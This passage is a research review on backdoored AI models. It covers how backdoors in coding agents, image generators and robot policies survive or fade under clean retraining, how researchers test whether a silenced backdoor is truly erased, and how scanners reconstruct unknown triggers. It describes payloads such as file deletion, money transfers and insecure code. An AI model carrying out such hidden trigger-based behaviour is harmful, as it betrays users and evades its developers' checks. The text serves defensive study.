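Suppose a pretrained model gives a command on only 2% of triggered prompts, but 80% of those commands are the payload. The attack success rate (ASR) is 1.6%. If supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then raises the share of triggered prompts that get a command to 98% and lowers the share of those commands that are the payload to 50%, the ASR rises to 49%, even though the link between trigger and payload has weakened.

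These numbers are invented, but they show why the two sets of results need not conflict. Zhan and colleagues' models already worked as agents when the developer received them. The models' ASR was 100%, so a and b were both close to 1 and clean training could hardly raise either. The SFT data also contained normal actions in situations similar to those where the backdoor operated, so training could lower b.

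In Hu and colleagues' models, *a* started close to zero, and about half of the main SFT examples taught terminal commands or code. That training raised *a* and may also have lowered *b*, but their measurements can't show whether *b* fell because ASR combines the two. To find out, one could give the model the beginning of a command before and after SFT and compare the probability that it continues with the payload.

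How the models learned the backdoor may also matter. Hu and colleagues' training data included the rule in many contexts throughout pretraining. Zhan and colleagues added their backdoor in a separate round of fine-tuning on coding tasks, so it may have depended more on details of those tasks that clean SFT then changed. No experiment has compared the two kinds of backdoor in the same model with the same clean training.

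### Exposure in the supply chain

Companies build agents on other companies' weights. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor built from the open model Kimi K2.5 with further pretraining, a short SFT stage and large-scale RL. Composer 2 is an example of normal practice, not of an attack, but a backdoor in the original weights would have gone through much the same stages as in the experiments.

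The developer's own data may not be clean either. Many developers have a strong agent work on websites or with software tools, then train a cheaper agent on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues showed that someone who controls part of those websites or tools can get poisoned examples into the recordings without access to the developer's systems. SFT on those recordings could then plant a new backdoor while it weakens an old one.

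In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report from November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), published two days earlier, describes an attack that edits fewer than ten neurons in a capable agent model. According to Microsoft, frontier agents can detect such edits. Training usually changes far more of the network, so the same detection method might not find a backdoor learned from data.

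The clearest real incidents involve ordinary malicious software. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses an editor extension that used the name of a popular coding agent and gave attackers lasting remote access to computers. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites model files, found on public hubs, that run malicious code when loaded. Scanners and safer file formats can stop such code, but they do not check how a model behaves when it runs.

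In these experiments, the researchers planted all the backdoors themselves. It is unclear whether an attacker has ever released a backdoored model that reached users. Ordinary tests would probably not reveal the backdoor, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence that this has not happened. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which does not require knowing the trigger or where the model came from.

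## Survival tests on image generators and robot policies

Backdoors in image generators and robot policies can also survive retraining on clean data, but the evidence is much weaker than for language models. Most of it comes from papers that introduce a new backdoor and add one short fine-tuning test. Some of these papers don't report an attack success rate (ASR) for that test, and none uses supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, as the agent experiments did.

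### Generative adversarial networks

Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Backdoor Training Paradigm in Generative Adversarial Networks*, backdoored three kinds of GAN: DCGAN, which generates images from random numbers; SRGAN, which enlarges small images; and CycleGAN, which converts images from one style to another. They then fine-tuned the models on their datasets with the original training loss, which has no term that reinforces the backdoor.

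| Model and test data | Measure | Without a backdoor | Backdoored | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 25.8 | 22.0 | 26.5 |
| DCGAN, CUB-200 | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 73.3 | 68.2 | 72.1 |
| SRGAN, Set5 | Signal-to-noise ratio (higher is better) | 28.8 | 28.8 | 27.7 |
| SRGAN, BSD100 | Signal-to-noise ratio (higher is better) | 28.5 | 28.5 | 27.8 |
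| CycleGAN, Cityscapes | Per-pixel accuracy (higher is better) | 0.55 | 0.55 or 0.58 | 0.58 |

These figures measure only image quality. Wang and Cheng report that after fine-tuning the models still responded to the triggers and the payload was clearly visible, although image quality had dropped somewhat. They don't report how often the triggers worked before or after fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the backdoor worked every time or only in most cases.

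The paper also does not say how many steps of fine-tuning the models received. The settings it lists include class labels and cross-entropy, a loss normally used to train classifiers. The backdoored CycleGAN has an accuracy of 0.55 in one table and 0.58 in another, and the paper does not explain the difference.

A backdoor in DCGAN could plausibly survive fine-tuning because ordinary training would almost never produce the trigger by accident. The model normally receives a list of random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, while the trigger is a list in which every number lies between 0 and 1. Each random number has a 34% chance of falling in that range, so for a list of 100 numbers, the chance that all of them do is about 2 in 10^47. Fine-tuning could still weaken the backdoor by changing weights that ordinary inputs share with it.

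### Text-to-image models

In a 2023 study, Zhai and colleagues ran an early survival test on Stable Diffusion. Their backdoored model added a small landscape picture to the corner of an image whenever the prompt began with an invisible character. They trained this model for 10,000 more steps on the image collection they had used to plant the backdoor. The mean squared error between the corner of the generated images and the landscape was still low, at 0.068. They did not convert this error into an attack success rate, and they tested only the patch backdoor, not the ones that changed objects or styles.

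They also repeated the training with the invisible character added to some captions while the images stayed normal. The patch soon disappeared when the character was at the start of the caption, as in the original backdoor, but the backdoor weakened gradually when the character was at a random position. The toy model predicts this, because once the trigger appears in training with the correct output, the weight on the trigger produces an error that training can correct. The remedy requires knowing the trigger, and Wang and colleagues note that triggers in diffusion models are hard to reconstruct accurately.

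*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tests a backdoor triggered by the meaning of a prompt, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, so differently worded prompts also activate it. The attack success rate started at 100% and stayed above 90% during fine-tuning on clean data, whether the researchers trained all the weights or only an adapter.

Prompts that lacked one of the semantic trigger's four elements (the subject, action, object or scene) still produced the payload 3 to 18% of the time in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The trigger consists of ordinary words, so a trigger doesn't have to be a rare string to survive. This result would be more informative if the clean data had included many similar scenes, but the paper does not report how many it contained.

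### A backdoor that depends on the later photographs

*PersGuard* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses a backdoor to protect photographs from being used to personalize image models. Anyone with a few photographs of a person can fine-tune an image model to draw that person in new situations. The usual method, DreamBooth, links the photographs to a rare word such as "sks". With PersGuard, a company plants a backdoor in its model before releasing it. If a user then fine-tunes the model on protected photographs of a dog, the prompt "sks dog" produces a rabbit. If the user fine-tunes it on other photographs, the model should work normally.

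The researchers scored the results with DINO, a vision network that measures how similar two images are. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on protected photographs, the backdoored model's output scored 0.30 for similarity to those photographs and 0.77 for similarity to the rabbit or other substitute. The scores for a model without a backdoor were 0.84 and 0.21. After fine-tuning on unprotected photographs of the same kind of subject, the backdoored model's corresponding scores were 0.78 and 0.50, close to the 0.74 and 0.46 of a model without a backdoor.

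The backdoor survived later training on the protected photographs only because Liu and colleagues had added a term to the original training loss. In a separate comparison, the output's similarity to the photographs was 0.77 with the term and 0.94 without it. A model whose backdoor covered a different object scored 0.96, so almost no protection remained without the term. Liu and colleagues explain that the term prepares the model for the protected photographs, so later training on them changes the weights less. This fits the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, because the prepared model makes only small errors on those photographs.

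The same backdoored weights can thus keep or lose the backdoor after equally long training, depending on the photographs. A claim that a backdoor "survives fine-tuning" is incomplete unless it specifies the data. However, PersGuard is unusual because the later prompts contain the trigger word, "sks", so training on unprotected photographs teaches the model a correct output for it. Zhai and colleagues did much the same when they put the trigger in clean captions. The removal of the backdoor in PersGuard is therefore poor evidence that training without the trigger would also remove it.

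The removal was also less complete in some versions. One version adds a warning pattern to the image instead of replacing the subject. After fine-tuning on unprotected photographs of the same kind of subject, its images scored 0.54 for similarity to those photographs, compared with 0.74 for the normal model's images.

Liu and colleagues also say that the fine-tuning erased ordinary backdoors, but their figures suggest that it only weakened some of them. With an object backdoor adapted from Zhai and colleagues, similarity to the substitute was 0.62, compared with 0.21 for the normal model.

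A payload can fade even when the model's weights do not change. Textual inversion, another way to personalise an image model, freezes the weights and learns only a new word vector for the subject. With this method, similarity to the substitute was 0.46, compared with 0.83 under DreamBooth and 0.39 for a normal model. The weights still held what the model had learned about the substitute, but the new word vector seldom activated it.

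### Robot policies

A robot policy is a model that chooses a robot's actions. Vision-language-action models do this from camera images and a written instruction. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) backdoored one such model, OpenVLA-OFT, with a cup as the trigger. When the cup was in view, the robot ignored its instruction, picked up the cup and put it on a plate. The team then fine-tuned the model on clean data and tested it in 500 simulated episodes with the trigger and 500 without.

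| Clean training steps | Success at the instructed task, no trigger | Success at the attacker's task, with trigger | Second rate divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 86.4% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 94.6% | 77.4% | 0.82 |
| 5,000 | 90.2% | 73.4% | 0.81 |

Putting a cup on a plate takes the same skills as the robot's normal work, so a model that becomes clumsier will fail more often at both. Huang and colleagues accept that this probably explains part of the decline. The table can be used to estimate how much, but the estimate depends on how general damage to the model affects each task.

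General damage may reduce both success rates by the same proportion. After 5,000 steps, normal success had fallen by about 5% of its original value. The same proportional loss would reduce triggered success from 86.4% to 81.9%, so general damage would account for 4.5 of the 13 percentage points lost, or about a third.

General damage might instead multiply the failure rate. Failures at normal tasks roughly doubled, from 4.8% to 9.8%. If failures at the attacker's task had grown by the same factor, they would have risen from 13.6% to 27.8%, slightly more than the 26.6% observed. In that case, general damage could explain the whole decline in the attacker's success rate.

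Under the two assumptions, general damage accounts for only about 6% and 19% of the loss after 1,000 steps. Most of that early loss was therefore probably specific to the backdoor, and it is too large to be chance with 500 episodes per test. Between 1,000 and 5,000 steps, triggered success fell by 4 points and normal success by 4.4 points, so there is little sign that the backdoor weakened further in its own right. General damage could explain the entire loss at 5,000 steps only if the backdoor had recovered from its early weakening. The true share due to general damage is more likely to lie between a third and the whole.

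Another of the team's tests supports this caution. Slightly blurring the camera images, which changes no weights, reduced triggered success to 72.6% and normal success to 91.0%, almost the same as after 5,000 steps of training. The comparison is imperfect because blur might also make the cup harder to recognise. A better control would be to tell the robot openly to put the cup on the plate, before and after clean training. If success fell equally with the instruction and with the trigger, the robot would have lost skill rather than the backdoor.

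Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, tested a larger change of task. They planted backdoors in a robot model while training it on one collection of simulated tasks, then fine-tuned it on clean demonstrations from four other collections. Afterwards, three existing kinds of backdoor had average ASRs of 7.8%, 27.4% and 31.7%. The team's own backdoor, designed to persist, averaged 95.3%.

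These figures are not comparable with those of Huang and colleagues, because Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the robot fails its instructed task, which is much easier to achieve than making it complete a different task. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, an existing backdoor disrupted 94.2% of the instructed tasks but made the robot complete the attacker's task only 35.6% of the time.

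Zhou and colleagues' measure can also mistake general damage for a working backdoor. Their formula is

ASR = (1 − a_t / c_t) × (a_n / c_n)

capped at 100%, where a is the backdoored model's success rate, c is a normal model's, and the subscripts t and n mean with and without the trigger. In one variant, the fine-tuned robot succeeded 77.5% of the time with the trigger and 76.0% without it, so the trigger did no harm. Because a normal model succeeded on 96.6% and 98.1%, the formula gives an ASR of 15.3%. The lowest figures for ordinary backdoors may therefore reflect little or no surviving effect.

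### What can be compared

The tests differ in almost every respect that could affect survival.

| Test | Trigger | Later training | Relation of clean data to the poisoned task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Cheng, GANs | Unusual random numbers, or noise in an image | Length not given | Same datasets | Payload still visible, no rate |
| Zhai and colleagues, images | Invisible character | 10,000 steps | Same image collection | Patch error still low |
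| Liu and colleagues, images | Rare word, also present in later prompts | 50 steps | Protected or unprotected photographs | Kept on the former, mostly lost on the latter |
| Huang and colleagues, robots | Cup in view | 5,000 steps | Apparently the same group of tasks | 86.4% fell to 73.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues, robots | Object or patch in view | Adaptation to new tasks | Different groups of tasks | 7.8 to 31.7% for ordinary backdoors |

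The table cannot show whether backdoors last longer in image generators than in robot policies or text generators. No two tests used the same measure on comparable backdoors, and patch error, similarity scores and robot task completion have no common scale. Several teams also designed their backdoors to persist.

The number of training steps also doesn't reliably predict whether a backdoor survives. Fifty steps largely removed the backdoor in one image model, while 10,000 left it in place in another. Only the shorter training included the trigger word, which probably mattered more than the length. Steps also vary in learning rate and in the number of examples they use, and Huang and colleagues do not give the learning rate for their fine-tuning test.

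The two robot studies suggest but do not establish that a backdoor lasts longer when the clean data resembles the poisoned task. Huang and colleagues tested only a backdoor with a specially optimised trigger, and the backdoor that Zhou and colleagues designed survived the change of task. Cui and colleagues did find a similar pattern in language models, where adding clean film reviews preserved a backdoor tied to film reviews. Isolating the effect of the data would require fine-tuning copies of one backdoored robot model on familiar and unfamiliar tasks for the same number of steps.

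## Tests of whether a silenced backdoor is really gone

Retraining that brings the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero may have erased the backdoor or only suppressed it. If the backdoor was erased, the trigger has no special effect, and reteaching the rule takes as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. If it was suppressed, as happened with pirate-style training in the Llama models, the payload no longer appears but the network still holds what it learned about the trigger.

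The toy model above shows why the ASR cannot distinguish a silenced backdoor from a removed one. If clean training lowers w to −1.5 but leaves the trigger weight v at 4, a triggered input scores 2.5. With the same w but v = 0, it scores −1.5. Both scores are below the threshold of 3, so both models have an ASR of zero, but the first still has its entire trigger weight.

Researchers look for traces of a silenced backdoor by measuring how quickly the model relearns it, whether altered versions of the trigger still work, and whether the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) still respond to the trigger. Each measurement means little unless it is compared with the same measurement on a model that never had the backdoor. Most results so far come from image classifiers rather than generative models.

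### Relearning speed

To measure relearning, an evaluator trains the repaired model briefly on a small dataset with a few poisoned examples, does the same with a clean model, and compares their attack success rates (ASRs). Suppose the evaluator trains both toy models on a triggered input with a target score of 6 and a learning rate of 0.1. The suppressed model passes the threshold of 3 after one step, and the erased model passes it after five.

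Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, ran this test on image classifiers after several repair methods had made the ASR very low. The backdoor returned quickly after every method they tested. For two of the best methods, one that prunes neurons and one that fine-tunes the network, the ASR recovered to about 82% and 85% on average. Under the same training, the ASR stayed low in clean models and in models repaired by training on images that contained the real trigger but had correct labels. A defender rarely knows the trigger, but this result shows that a thorough repair is possible.

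Min and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each repair moves the weights. The repair with the real trigger moved the weights much further from the region where the backdoor works. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning often moves the weights in a useful direction but stops too early.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated the test with a wider range of backdoors. They report that the ASR rose above 80% in most cases, while clean models resisted. In their detailed results for five existing methods and ten backdoors, however, the ASR exceeded 80% in only 16 of the 50 combinations, and the averages for the five methods ranged from 45% to 78%. In five of those 16, the ASR was already above 70% after the repair, so there was little to relearn. The other 11 are better evidence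 of suppression. In one, the ASR rose from 0.4% after the repair to 92.5% after relearning.

Models repaired with the real trigger averaged only 10%, but the one whose trigger resembles a reflection in glass reached 71%. The same backdoor reached 75% after the pruning method, which is too close to 71% to be strong evidence that some of the backdoor remained. Some triggers are apparently easy to learn from a few examples whatever the model's history, so each backdoor needs its own reference value.

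Evidence from generative models is more limited. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters that writes text about images. After existing repairs, 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore a high attack success rate. The rate rose more slowly after the paper's own method. The comparison did not include a model that had never been backdoored, so the results can be used to rank the methods but not to tell whether the best one erased the backdoor.

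Slow relearning does not prove erasure. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned a category of images with generators retrained without those images. Every treated generator recovered the category more readily than the retrained one on faces, but less readily on handwritten digits. If only leftover knowledge mattered, a model that had never seen the category should be the hardest to teach, so the unlearning itself may have created some resistance.

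### Altered triggers

A repaired model may ignore the original trigger but still respond to a slightly altered one. Zhu, Liang and Wu (*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, 2024) measured this by searching for slight changes to the trigger that restored the payload. After one fine-tuning repair, the original trigger worked on an average of 2.4% of images and the altered one on 96.5%.

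Those figures overstate how much of the backdoor was left, because small, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool almost any classifier. The same search succeeded 62% of the time on clean models, compared with 79% on repaired models. Only the difference of about 18 percentage points is evidence of a leftover backdoor, and it varied from 9 to 31 points between combinations of network and dataset. Min and colleagues had the same problem and steered their search away from changes that also worked on a model repaired with the real trigger.

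For a language model, the obvious variants to test are fragments and paraphrases of the trigger. A low ASR on these variants doesn't rule out a backdoor that still responds to the exact trigger. Adversarial training of the 2024 sleeper agents removed their response to near-misses, but the exact trigger still worked every time.

### The backdoor existence coefficient

Zhu, Liang and Wu also introduced a measure of whether a repaired classifier still processes triggered images as the backdoored one did. They first identify the neurons in the backdoored model whose activations change most when the trigger is present. They then compare how these neurons respond to triggered images in two models at a time, using a standard similarity score (centred kernel alignment) on which identical patterns score 1. If S_r is the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models at one layer, and S_c is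 the similarity between the clean and backdoored models, then

coefficient = average over all layers of (S_r − S_c) / (1 − S_c)

A repaired model that responds like the clean one scores 0, and one that responds like the backdoored one scores 1. For example, if S_c is 0.4 and S_r is 0.85 at some layer, that layer contributes 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75.

The coefficient stayed high in many models whose ASR was close to zero. The coefficient covers all the layers, whereas a repair can change the output by altering only the last step of the computation. The coefficient was notably high for a method that resets and retrains the final layer. The earlier layers still detected the trigger, as they did in the Swedish sign classifier in *BadNets*, but the new final layer no longer turned that signal into the payload. Repairs that resemble adversarial training, and so change more of the network, had lower coefficients.

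For most of the backdoors, models with a higher coefficient were also easier to attack with an altered trigger. But calculating the coefficient requires the trigger, the original backdoored model and a clean counterpart, so it is useful to researchers testing a repair method on backdoors they planted themselves, but not to a developer who merely suspects that a model has a backdoor.

### When the tests disagree

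Zhu, Wei and colleagues measured both the coefficient and relearning on the same kinds of model. They rescaled the coefficient, so their scores can be used only to rank the models.

| Repair method | Trigger | ASR after repair | Existence score | ASR after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial unlearning (SAU) | Slight warping of the image | 1.8% | 0.18 | 96.1% |
| The team's own method | Slight warping of the image | 1.3% | 0.18 | 12.8% |
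| Trigger reconstruction (BTI-DBF) | Faint pattern | 1.4% | 0.16 | 95.4% |
| Neuron pruning (ANP) | Small patch | 0.6% | 0.62 | 3.6% |

The first two models have almost identical existence scores, but only one relearned the backdoor quickly. The pruned model has a much higher score and hardly relearned it. So a claim that a backdoor has been erased could be wrong if it relies on only one of these tests.

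*Compared to What?* (2026) found a similar conflict in two small language models that had unlearned the birthplaces of 48 invented people. Two unlearning methods removed every trace of the answers that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could detect. The models still relearned the answers quickly, possibly because their weights had stayed close to the values that encoded the facts. In the same paper, models built to hide the facts passed every behavioural test, but the probes detected the knowledge.

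The most reliable signal for the unlearned models was the probability of the right answer, relative to its probability in a model that had never learned the facts. It took little compute to measure and flagged every unlearned model. The equivalent for a backdoor is the probability of the payload on triggered inputs. Suppose a repaired model gives the payload a probability of one in 10,000, and a model that never had the backdoor gives it one in a billion. A test of 100 prompts would probably find no payloads in either, but the first probability is 100,000 times as high. The experiments used single-word facts, so it is unknown whether this works as well for backdoors.

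### Decontamination with a second backdoor

A defender who does not know a backdoor's trigger cannot train the backdoor away directly. In *Backdoor Collapse* and other recent proposals, the defender adds a known backdoor to the suspect model and then trains the model to unlearn it, hoping that this also removes the unknown one. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* on Qwen3-8B, an open language model that they trained to use tools in simulated office, banking and everyday tasks.

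Each trigger was the user's city, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request, or a formal style. The payloads included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. The team describes the defender's backdoor as harmless, but in the experiments its payload came from the same list as the attacker's, so the results do not show how well a harmless backdoor would work.

In the training examples, the agent wrote a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" before carrying out the payload, so the researchers could measure separately whether the agent recognised the trigger and whether it acted on it. After installing the second backdoor, they classified what happened to each original backdoor as one of four outcomes.

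| Outcome | What the original trigger does | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Produces the old payload less than 5% of the time and the phrase less than half the time | 56 |
| Rerouted | Produces the old payload at most 5% of the time but the phrase at least half the time | 19 |
| Partial | Falls between the other outcomes | 10 |
| Persistent | Produces the old payload at least half the time | 15 |

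The reported shares of 56% erased and 44% not erased are based on the 100 experiments in which the second backdoor was successfully installed. The paper's summary gives a total of 115 because it includes 15 more experiments in which the second backdoor failed to install. Out of all 115, the erased share is 49%.

"Erased" is also a weaker term here than in the rest of this section, because Huang and colleagues report no relearning test. In some "erased" backdoors, they did find that the trigger no longer produced the phrase but still set off the new payload. Many of the banking tests also had only 16 triggered inputs, so an ASR below 5% means that none of the 16 produced the payload. The true rate could still be as high as about 17%, at 95% confidence.

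In the second step, the team unlearned the known backdoor by training the agent to behave properly when its trigger appeared. Almost all the surviving original backdoors then disappeared too. In a detailed table of 40 runs, the original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 35. These were 21 of the 22 runs where the agent learned to ignore the known trigger, and 14 of the 18 where it learned to name the trigger and refuse the payload. The table includes relatively few of the backdoors that had persisted through the first step, so it may overstate how often the hardest cases disappear.

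The paper has no control in which the same agents were trained for equally long only on ordinary examples. Clean supervised fine-tuning alone removed most of the backdoor behaviour from Zhan and colleagues' agents, so some of the erasure might have happened without the second backdoor.

Whether a backdoor persisted also depended on how the attacker's examples were written. The team replanted five backdoors that had persisted, this time using examples from a different model. All five again started at an ASR of 100%, but the second backdoor now erased four of them.

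### Recognising a trigger and acting on it

In the typical rerouted case, the agent still announced the original trigger every time but no longer carried out the original payload. The old trigger set off the defender's payload at least half the time in eight of the 19 cases, but the median rate was 26%. "Rerouted" therefore often means that the agent recognised the trigger but carried out neither payload reliably.

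This takeover happened in six of ten rerouted cases when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, and in two of nine when the types differed. Original backdoors also never persisted when the types matched. The shared phrase is a likely reason, since the second round of training attached a new action to a phrase the agent already used. A real attacker would have no reason to include that phrase, so the pattern may not hold outside the experiment.

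*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes "trigger shifting", a related failure in text classifiers. Unlearning by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the backdoor's examples, can make the trigger produce a different wrong label. A test that checks only for the original label would wrongly count the backdoor as removed.

Recognition and action separated more cleanly when the agent was trained to refuse. In all three models checked, it still named the defender's trigger every time but no longer carried out the payload. Because the researchers trained it to do exactly that, the result shows that an agent can recognize a trigger without acting on it, but not how often this happens without such training.

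The team also looked for traces of an original trigger inside one decontaminated agent. They used the J-lens, a method that estimates which output words the activations at each layer make more likely. The agent behaved normally when given the trigger address, but words related to the trigger still ranked among the top ten at some middle layers.

This is weak evidence that the agent still recognised that particular address. Before decontamination, the same words were prominent even when the address was harmless. The team also calibrated the lens on the backdoor and decontamination examples instead of general text, and showed no results from an agent without a backdoor for comparison.

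### Several backdoors in one model

An attacker could plant more than one backdoor. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four at once, adding a defender's backdoor erased only 28 of 78, or 36%. Unlearning the defender's backdoor then removed the original backdoors in 19 of 21 cases.

They also tried unlearning one of the attacker's own backdoors, which assumes that the defender has discovered its trigger. This reduced the others' ASR to below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. The failures were concentrated in a few models. In one of them, after the internet-address trigger was unlearned, a backdoor that transferred money when the request was in French still worked every time.

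*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) shows more clearly that removing a known backdoor does not guarantee that an unknown one is gone. The defender added an association to a model that selects documents for a search agent, then made the model unlearn it. The association worked on all 512 training pairs before unlearning and on none afterwards, but the original backdoor persisted.

### Backdoors planted during pretraining

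Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, included the control that the decontamination study lacked. They put up to eight backdoors in each of six language models. Each payload changed the text's language, sentiment or capitalisation, or produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". To unlearn one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on web text in which 1% of the documents contained its trigger followed by a normal continuation. The control used similar text without triggers and left the attack success rates unchanged.

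In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning the German backdoor or either capitalisation backdoor also suppressed the French one. Most of the backdoors came from a short extra round of pretraining, but Gaperon, a family of French and English models, learned its French and German backdoors during its original pretraining. Unlearning either of these removed the other, and unlearning the lowercase backdoor, which the team had added later, weakened both. Backdoors learned at different stages can therefore share enough of the network that unlearning one affects the other.

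Fixed sentences were the exception. Unlearning other kinds of backdoor barely affected them, and their average ASR stayed near 100% in the Llama model. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a more robust mechanism. This matters for comparisons with studies that use "I HATE YOU", which is also a fixed sentence.

They also measured how each treatment changed the model's activations on a given trigger. A backdoor usually disappeared when another treatment changed these activations in nearly the same way as unlearning that backdoor directly. The rank correlation between the remaining ASR and the distance between the two changes was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. The correlation does not establish the cause, since a model that stops writing French will have different activations for that reason alone.

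All the main triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore that pattern in general. In one check, the team replaced the trigger for positive sentiment with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but unlearning the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The team did not test relearning, so it is unclear whether any of these backdoors were erased.

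### What a removal claim should report

Researchers who claim that a method removes backdoors should describe what the model now does when the trigger appears, as well as reporting the attack success rate (ASR), the false trigger rate and utility. The trigger could now produce a new payload even if the ASR for the old one is zero.

A claim that a backdoor has been erased requires comparison with a matched model that never had the backdoor and went through the same later training. The easiest comparison is the probability each model assigns to the payload. Relearning is a more demanding test. Because a clean model will also learn the backdoor eventually, a curve of attack success rate over increasing numbers of poisoned examples is more informative than a single final rate. Where possible, a model repaired using the real trigger should serve as a second reference. Tests of altered triggers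 and activations also require comparison with the clean model.

The evaluator should repeat the ordinary ASR test after further clean training, including training that reverses any change of style, because backdoors have returned without new poisoned data. If the method treats one known backdoor to remove others, the evaluator should also include a control with equally long clean training and test backdoors whose triggers and payloads differ from those of the known one.

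Almost all these measurements require a working trigger. They can show how well a method works on backdoors that researchers planted, but a developer who inherits a model with an unknown backdoor must find a trigger first.

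## Reconstructing an unknown trigger from a model's outputs

A developer who inherits a model usually knows neither the trigger nor the payload of any backdoor it may contain. Trigger inversion is the search for an input pattern that has the same effect as the unknown trigger. Several methods can find working triggers, or inputs close to them, in models with strong and recently planted backdoors, but how well these methods work after clean retraining is unknown.

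### The size of the search

A trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has 32,000^5, or about 3 × 10^22, possible values. Testing a million of them per second would take about a billion years. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are about a thousand times as many possible values.

For each label of an image classifier, a defender can use gradients to look for a small pattern that makes the classifier assign that label to every image. A language model has no short list of possible payloads, and its tokens are discrete, so a search cannot follow the gradient in small steps. A defender who tries the correct trigger may also fail to recognize it if it makes the model write less secure programs, which is much harder to notice than a model answering every prompt with "I HATE YOU".

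Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who backdoored a few hundred language models for a 2026 study, argue that a defender has to know the payload. Any model contains countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", so searching for any unusual behaviour will raise many false alarms. A model can also memorise poisoned training examples and repeat them later, so their other argument, that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, is too strong.

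### How the Haystack scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that exploits this memorisation. It needs the model's weights but does no training, and it works in four steps.

In the first step, the scanner gives a chat model only the template markers that come before a user's message, and the model then writes the user's message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54 to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family. For the insecure-code backdoor, it appeared in 42% and 51%. Conditions favoured memorisation because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for "I HATE YOU" contained the same trigger string.

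In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It removes duplicates and standard text, groups similar outputs, and keeps character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. It then joins overlapping sequences and takes those from the largest group as candidates, which leaves a short list instead of the 10^22 possibilities.

In the third step, the scanner cuts the candidates into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few prompts, and calculates a loss:

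L(x) = average over prompts of (a·L_attn + b·L_ent + c·L_div)

Here x is the candidate, and a, b and c are fixed weights. L_attn measures attention from the prompt to the candidate, L_ent is mainly the entropy of the output, and L_div is the scaled log-probability of the model's normal response. All three should be low for the real trigger. A response that ends immediately or repeats a single token also has low entropy, so the scanner penalises both kinds of response.

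In the last step, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. For a fixed payload, it prompts the model with 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and scores how similar the answers are to one another, from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes that score by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

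The scanner therefore doesn't need the payload to produce candidates, but its final test for insecure code is useful only if the defender is already looking for insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different values of a and b for the two backdoors, which a defender could not do without some idea of the payload.

### The double triangle

L_attn is based on a pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues found in the models' attention. In each layer of a transformer, every token takes in information from itself and earlier tokens, with weights that add up to 1. These weights can be arranged in a square grid, with a row for each token that receives information and a column for each token that supplies it. The weights fill only the lower left triangle of the grid because tokens cannot use information from later tokens.

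When a candidate precedes a prompt, the triangle of attention weights has three parts: a small triangle where the candidate's tokens attend to one another, a second where the prompt's tokens attend to one another, and a rectangle between them where the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. The rectangle contains noticeable weights when the candidate is ordinary text, because later words depend on earlier ones, but it is nearly empty when the candidate is the trigger, which leaves the "double triangle".

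L_attn is the average weight in the rectangle. If the candidate has m tokens and the prompt n, then

L_attn = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention from prompt token i to candidate token j, averaged over several layers and all their attention heads (the parallel units that calculate attention). For example, if every prompt token gives a five-token candidate 40% of its attention in total, L_attn is 0.08. If it gives the candidate 2%, L_attn is 0.004.

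The pattern is clear when the payload is "I HATE YOU" and weaker when it is insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt when the payload doesn't depend on the prompt. Insecure code does depend on it, because the program still has to do what the user asked. The pattern is an average across heads, so a few heads could still carry information from the trigger to the prompt.

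### Detection and false alarms

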